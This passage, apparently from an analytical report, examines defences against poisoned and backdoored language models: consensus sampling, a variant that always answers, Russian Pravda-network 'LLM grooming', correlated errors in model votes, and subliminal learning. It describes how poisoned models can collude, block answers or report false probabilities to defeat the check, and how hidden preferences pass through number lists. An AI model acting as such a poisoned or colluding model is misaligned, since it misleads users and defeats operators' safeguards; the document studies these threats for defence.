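A system that always abstains has no risk, but it is useless. How often consensus sampling abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. To calculate the overlap of two models, take the lower of their two probabilities for each possible answer and add up the results. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never give the same answer have an overlap of 0. In the example, models 1 and 2 have an overlap of

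0.50 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.90.

When two of three models are safe, an attempt succeeds with probability at least half this overlap. For any answer, only the poisoned model can give a lower probability than both safe models, so the second-lowest of the three probabilities is at least as high as the lower of the two safe ones. The mean of the two lowest is at least half the second-lowest, and summing this mean over all answers gives at least half the overlap.

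If the two safe models overlap by only 0.2, an attempt succeeds at least 10 per cent of the time. The chance of abstaining is then at most

0.9^*R*.

The chance of abstention is 35 per cent after 10 attempts and falls below 10 per cent after 22. With 22 attempts, the bound on the risk is 22 times the mean risk of the safe models. An operator whose models overlap poorly therefore has to accept either frequent abstention or a weaker guarantee.

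For the models in the first example, the formula limits the chance of abstention to 0.55³, or 16.6 per cent. A poisoned model could reach that limit by giving a probability of 1 to a fourth answer that the safe models never use. An attacker can therefore block answers as well as corrupt them. The limit on abstention holds only if more than half the models are safe. With two models and *s* = 1, a single poisoned model can make the system abstain on every question, although the bound on harmful answers still holds.

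Frequent abstention can be a useful warning. If model 3 were sound and gave the probabilities 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01, the system would abstain on about one in 8,000 questions instead of one in eight. If abstentions then suddenly became common for prompts containing a certain phrase, a developer would have good reason to suspect a trigger. This works only if the models usually agree, since otherwise the extra abstentions would not stand out.

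Models can also disagree because one of them is more accurate, as with the rare-disease drug that CleanGen would replace. If the other two of the three models give the right drug a probability of only 0.02, each attempt returns it 2 per cent of the time, so the more accurate model contributes almost nothing. One advantage of consensus sampling is that it may abstain and leave the question to a doctor, unless the other two models agree on the same wrong drug.

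### Short answers and long texts

The system compares exact texts, so two models that agree about the facts can still have almost no overlap in the texts they are likely to produce. Earlier work on copyright shows how large this difficulty is. To stop a model from reproducing protected works in its training data, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, divided the data in two so that each protected work was in only one half. They trained a model on each half and drew answers in proportion to the lower of the probabilities the two models gave them. Consensus sampling with *k* = 2, *s* = 1 and no limit on attempts produces the same distribution of answers.

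The copyright problem closely resembles a backdoor. Suppose two models each reproduce one protected text half the time, but not the same text, and otherwise behave alike. Each model gives the other's text a probability of zero, so the combined system reproduces neither.

Vyas and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of language models, each trained on a different part of a public collection of web text. They calculated a bound on how much more likely the combined model was than either original to write a given token. For models with 350 million parameters, the bound averaged 0.228 bits per token, which corresponds to an overlap of about 2^(−0.228), or 85 per cent, on a typical token. For models with 125 million parameters, the bound was 0.508 bits, or an overlap of about 70 per cent. The combined models also predicted text slightly better than either original, so this level of protection did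 not reduce quality.

The overlap of 85 per cent applies to a single token. Over an answer of 100 tokens, it compounds to 2^(−22.8), or about one in 7 million. This is only a rough lower estimate, and the true overlap could be much higher. But if it is anywhere near one in 7 million, the system would abstain on practically every question.

Overlap falls more slowly with answer length when models are consistent in small choices of style. Suppose one safe model writes "10%" with a probability of 0.8 and "10 per cent" with a probability of 0.2, and another has the opposite preference. Their overlap on this choice is 0.4. If an answer contains ten percentages and both models choose independently each time, the overlap falls to about 0.04. If each model instead keeps to whichever form it used first, the overlap stays at 0.4 however long the answer is. A good language model tends to be consistent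 in this way, so long answers may overlap more than they would if each choice were independent.

Short answers in a fixed form are the easiest case. When the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", models that agree on the answer overlap completely. A chemical formula or the name of a drug may also work well, even if nobody can list the possible answers in advance. An operator could therefore ask for only the name of the drug, and a doctor could supply the reasons. This would prevent harmless differences in wording from causing abstention.

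The three researchers suggest several ways to increase the overlap on longer answers, most of which rely on a small model that is too weak to hide anything clever in its output. Large models might give the small model short hints or check whether its answer is valid. Developers could also train the large models to write much like the small one. *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already combined a large model with a small benign one to reduce the effects of poisoned data, though without abstention. A hint from a poisoned model might still mislead the small model, so these designs would need testing against an attacker.

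Another proposal is to accept answers more readily by multiplying every acceptance ratio by 2^*L*, up to a maximum of 1. This raises the bound on the risk by the same factor. In the three-model example, *L* = 1 reduces abstention from 12 to 2.4 per cent and raises the chance of C from 1.7 to 2.7 per cent. The justification for the extra risk is that an attacker who has not seen the safe models would also find it hard to write text to which those models assign high probability. This is a reasonable guess about most attackers, but it is not proven.

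Efforts to increase overlap also work against the main assumption. Models from different developers, trained on different data, are less likely to share a backdoor but also less likely to write the same text. Training them to resemble each other reduces abstention, but the operator has to make sure it does not also spread the poison.

### The test with images

There is little published evidence that the method works in practice. The three researchers tested it with image generators on 30 prompts. The rate of harmful images was 0.33 when they picked a generator at random and zero when they used consensus sampling. The system abstained on 37 per cent of prompts when it had one attempt, and on none when it had four.

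The drop in abstention is about what the theory predicts. If each attempt fails 37 per cent of the time, four in a row fail 1.9 per cent of the time, or about half a prompt in 30. But 30 prompts are too few to rule out a harmful-output rate of several per cent. The researchers call the experiment a sanity check. It shows that the steps can work with real generators, but it provides little evidence about poisoned language models or long answers.

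### A version that always answers

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, proposed a version called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which they first released in December 2025. They argue that people who need help with mathematics, programming or a diagnosis can't use a system that keeps declining to answer. Their version makes the same *R* attempts, but it keeps the rejected answers and their acceptance ratios. If every attempt fails, the system enters what they call the trace phase:

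1. It makes a shortlist of the rejected answers with the highest acceptance ratios. The shortlist holds *s* answers, or *R* if that is smaller.
2. For each answer on the shortlist, it adds up the *k* − *s* highest probabilities that any models gave it.
3. It returns the answer with the largest total.

Adding up the highest probabilities is meant to defeat poisoned models that collude by assigning very low probabilities to good answers. These models can lower a good answer's acceptance ratio, but not the probabilities that safe models assign to it.

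The same step can favour a harmful answer. In the three-model example, the shortlist has two places and each answer's total is its highest single probability, which is 0.90 for C, 0.60 for A and 0.49 for B. If the three rejected answers are A, B and C, C's low acceptance ratio keeps it off the shortlist, and the system returns A. If they are A, C and C, the shortlist contains A and C, and the system returns C because its total is higher.

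Rejected answers are often C because the poisoned model generates it so frequently. In this example, when repeated answers count separately, the trace phase returns C, the harmful answer, on about 65 per cent of the questions on which the original system would have abstained. This raises the overall chance of C from 1.7 to about 9.6 per cent, more than three times the 3 per cent bound of ordinary consensus sampling.

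This doesn't contradict the published proof, because the new bound has an additional term:

*R* × (mean risk of the *s* safest models) + (chance that all *R* attempts fail) × (risk of the trace phase).

Cui and colleagues treat the second part as negligible, assuming that fewer than half the models are unsafe, that the models overlap at least a little, and that the operator allows enough attempts. Ten attempts would be enough in the example, since all ten fail only 0.09 per cent of the time. But if each attempt succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, as might easily happen with longer texts, all ten would fail 90 per cent of the time. Most answers would then come from the trace phase, which the original guarantee does not cover.

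The experiments used probabilities derived from three of Alibaba's Qwen models on two collections of harmful requests. The researchers simulated the unsafe models by altering these probabilities. They recorded only whether each answer came from a safe or an unsafe model, without judging its content. Their "safe rate" is the share of runs that ended with an answer from a safe model, so an abstention lowers consensus sampling's rate as much as an answer from an unsafe model does. The table lists abstentions and answers from unsafe models separately.

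| Test | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Fewer than half unsafe | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable version | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
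| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The reliable version gave far more answers from safe models and was about as fast as the original. It also returned an answer from an unsafe model about twice as often in the first and last tests. An unsafe model can give a harmless answer, as model 3 does when it answers B, so the share of harmful answers may be smaller. Which version is better depends on what happens after an abstention. A hospital that can pass the question to a doctor would probably prefer the original, while a service with nobody to take over might prefer the reliable version if a wrong answer does little damage.

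Even in the most favourable of these tests, consensus sampling failed to answer in more than 70 per cent of runs. When the unsafe models colluded, it abstained even more often, and most of the few answers it gave came from unsafe models.

Cui and colleagues propose two additions. In the first, the system flips a coin after *R* failed attempts and either abstains or enters the trace phase. In the three-model example, this would reduce the chance of C to about 5.7 per cent, and the system would abstain 6 per cent of the time. In the second, when someone later finds that an answer was harmful, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and excludes it from similar questions. In simulations, about 90 per cent of the models identified in this way were unsafe. This feedback depends on someone recognising the harm, so it would not help with the undetectable harm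 that consensus sampling was designed for.

Like CleanGen, both versions need probabilities that many commercial services do not reveal. For those services, Cui and colleagues suggest having each model score the answer instead, but have not tested this. A poisoned model could then give a false score. If model 3 still wrote C 90 per cent of the time but reported a probability of zero for it, the acceptance ratio for C would rise from 3.3 to 75 per cent, and a single attempt would return C 23 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. To keep the guarantee, the operator has to run all the models and calculate the probabilities directly.

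## When the compared models share the same false data

Consensus sampling protects a user only if enough of the models are safe on the question asked, and models are not safe on a question if they have all absorbed the same false claim about it from their training data. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, may be an attempt to get the same false claims about the news into many models.

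### Two audits of the Pravda network

The network started in April 2022 and had about 150 domains by early 2025. It only republishes material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials, in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English sites had only 955 visitors a month. The non-profit concluded that the intended audience was probably AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

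NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether ten leading chatbots repeated this material. It put 15 false claims to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation (full report reproduced in AI Incident Database, 2025). In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time.

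Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, all among NewsGuard's 10 |
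| Prompts | 15 claims, each in 3 styles | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The chatbots linked to the network at fairly similar rates across the audits, so the results differ mainly in how often the chatbots endorsed what they found there. In the second audit, only four of the 34 answers with a link used it to support a false claim.

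The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. In NewsGuard's test, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim, although the app had never been available in Ukraine. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for its three prompt styles, each of which produced 150 answers. The published total doesn't rule out the extreme case in which the malicious prompts worked every time and the other 300 answers contained only one false claim.

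The scoring may have differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with no more than a warning to be careful. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of lumping together claims that chatbots repeated and claims they flagged as disinformation. This seems overstated, since NewsGuard's rules had a separate category for refutations, but nobody can check how NewsGuard applied those rules without the full prompts and answers.

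The second audit also took place almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, and five of the audit's 13 questions came from that report. By then the companies could have corrected those answers, and journalists could have written about the claims. In an informal test that UTS (2025) published that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called two of the claims from NewsGuard's report false and linked to fact-checkers.

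Alyukov and colleagues blame the remaining errors on data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever else exists. Their three questions on well-known subjects, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, never produced a link to the network. Of the 34 links, 20 came from five questions about obscure details, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. This fits their explanation, but they wrote those five questions to match claims found only in Pravda stories, so a search was unlikely to return much else.

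*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network does so, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Either way, the chatbots someone compares may all find the same false page.

### Training or live search

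Neither audit shows that the false claims came from training data. A chatbot may repeat a claim because its model learned it in training, or because a live search put an article containing it in the model's input. Only the first is training data poisoning. NewsGuard wrote mainly about "retrieved data", but press reports blurred the difference, as in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

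At least one of NewsGuard's examples almost certainly came from live search. A chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its report on 6 March. No developer is likely to have collected the article, trained a model on it and released that model within two weeks.

The origin of the other false answers is less clear. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to the network, while Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links. In total, 17 of the false answers did not cite a Pravda page in support. The chatbots may have learned those claims in training, found them on another site or guessed. Repeating the questions with search turned off would help separate these possibilities, but neither audit reports such a test.

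A chatbot's operator can block a website from search results immediately, but that does not remove a claim the model has already learned. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the makers of a multilingual model tried to keep such claims out of their training text by removing the network's domains and filtering Russian-language pages on topics where Russian law suppresses opposing views. Their precaution is not evidence that the propaganda would have changed the model.

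False claims can also get past a block on known domains. The network keeps adding domains, and the state media it copies from carry the same stories. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles cite Pravda sites, so a claim could reach a model through Wikipedia, which no developer would exclude.

Either route can lead cross-validation of outputs to support a false claim. Someone who put NewsGuard's question about Truth Social to all ten chatbots and trusted the majority would have accepted a false claim, because six repeated it. One chatbot supported it with three articles, all from the same Pravda site. The six may have had several sources or only one, and counting their answers does not show which.

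Copying also weakens a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, because slightly reworded copies of one story on 150 sites could end up in the training data of many of the voting models.

### What a shared fault does to a majority

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

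3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent. The vote is wrong less than a third as often as one model.

Now suppose half of each model's errors come from a fault common to all three, such as the same false article. This fault makes them all wrong on 5 per cent of questions. On the remaining 95 per cent, each model errs independently with probability *q*. Its total error rate is still 10 per cent, so 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, and *q* is about 0.053. The chance of a wrong majority is then

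0.05 + 0.95 × (3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³) = 0.058,

or about 5.8 per cent. Each model is exactly as accurate as before, but the vote is wrong twice as often.

Adding more models does not solve this, as the next table shows.

| Models voting | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

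The last column can never fall below 5 per cent, because adding models does not help on questions where they all share the fault. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar floor from a more general model and fits that model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks.

A stricter rule, accepting an answer only when all three models agree and abstaining otherwise, helps even less. If the models' errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 per cent of questions. With the shared fault, all three are wrong on 5 per cent, 50 times as many. Abstaining catches only the errors on which the models disagree, and the shared fault leads them to give the same wrong answer.

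### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers tested the assumption of independent errors long before language models existed. In *N*-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other.

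Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the rest were each right more than 99 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the failures were independent.

The pattern is clearer in a single pair of programs, one from each university. One failed on 2,297 inputs and the other on 936. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they did so on 325.

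The students made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong, not because they had copied from each other or from a false source. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults they examined came from a flaw in the specification. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce such faults.

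Some supporters of *N*-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. They had claimed only that voting could be less reliable than the theory of independent errors predicts, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the first 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, while about 115 such cases would be expected if failures were independent. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they traced many of these shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

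Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed about 416 times on average, slightly more often than the average program. The benefit therefore depended heavily on which programs were in the group, and someone without a large set of known answers could not have told a good group from a bad one.

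### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same problem in more than 350 language models. Two models that know different things will both answer many easy questions correctly, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared faults. They therefore looked only at questions both models got wrong, and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

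One of their datasets had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Models choosing among the wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, but the real models agreed 60 per cent of the time on average. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choices.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, but using models from different companies reduced the agreement only slightly. In the dataset with 71 models, having the same company added about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, and the researchers' fitted formula gives an agreement rate of about 74 per cent for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A defender who picks the best model from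 each of several companies may therefore be choosing models whose errors are especially similar.

These figures do not show how much of the agreement comes from shared training data. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models trained on entirely different text would probably agree more often than random guessers, just as the students did. Whatever the cause, agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems.

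When models share the same false data, a vote among them can be less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the other models often outvoted it.

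Similar errors also limit the value of averaging numerical answers. According to a formula in *Hidden Clones* (2026), *n* models whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this with 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.591, so 30 estimates were worth only 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65. Even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/0.591, or 1.7.

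*Hidden Clones* considers giving each model family one vote, so that a large family of similar models can't outvote the rest. This should help when models share errors mainly because they belong to the same family. In the test with rough estimates, though, models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than other models, so the rule would have helped little.

### Whether different model families are enough

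Using different families has a clearer advantage against poison that depends on how a model started out. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
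2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and the marks between them.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

A person checking the lists would see only numbers. The effect appears mainly when teacher and student come from the same base model, the pretrained model that developers then fine-tune. Draganov and colleagues cite results in which the effect fell almost to zero when Qwen, a model from Alibaba, trained on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One proposed explanation is that particular numbers become associated with "cat" inside a model, and that two models share these associations only if they began with the same parameters.

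The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The students mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 per cent of answers when the test began with the same standing instruction as the training, compared with 8.9 per cent for the original model. Without that instruction, the same students mentioned wolves in 12.9 per cent. The effect appeared when the researchers trained a small adapter, but not when they trained all of the model's parameters. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

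Subliminal learning is still a reason to check where a reference model's training examples came from. If CleanGen's reference model shares a base model with the suspect model and was trained on examples the suspect model generated, it might pick up the suspect model's hidden preference, and comparing the two models would then fail to detect it.

A different base model would probably prevent this, but it is not a general defence. Draganov and colleagues found in 2026 that poisoned data can affect several model families despite data filters.

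Two products may also share a base model without appearing to. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested open models on Russian disinformation, including Lapa, which its developers built on Google's Gemma. The study suggests that Lapa's answers in Russian may rely on what Gemma learned in pretraining. If so, comparing Lapa with another version of Gemma would be a poor check on those answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

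### Which kinds of independence matter

The most useful kind of independence depends on where the fault could have entered. A defender choosing models to compare can check four things separately.

| Models differ in | Fault this can keep out of some of them | Fault that can remain in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poison in one dataset | The same false story copied into every dataset |
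| Supplier | Tampering by one company's employee or contractor | Poison on web pages that every company collects |
| Base model | A backdoor planted in one model's pretraining | Poison that reaches every model in fine-tuning |
| Factual source | One publisher's false claim | A mistake that all the sources make |

Comparing models works best against a backdoor when they have different training data and different base models. An attacker who has poisoned one base model reaches every product built on it, whichever company sells it. Using different suppliers helps mainly against insiders, and it provides little protection if both suppliers bought their fine-tuning examples from the same contractor.

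The factual source matters most when checking for a false claim, because even models with different data, suppliers and base models may search the same web. The defender has to trace each report back to whoever first made the claim, not just count the websites that carry it, so 150 Pravda sites repeating one state broadcaster count as one source. A database of facts can help if its contents did not come from that same source.

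A defender can also measure shared errors directly, by giving the models questions with known answers and counting how often they choose the same wrong one. This would identify pairs such as the models from Google and Writer, whatever the reason for their similarity. It would not detect a shared backdoor, and it is little help with a false claim that appeared after the test.

Asking an eleventh chatbot about the Truth Social claim would have added little. The company that runs the app could have said whether it had ever been available in Ukraine.
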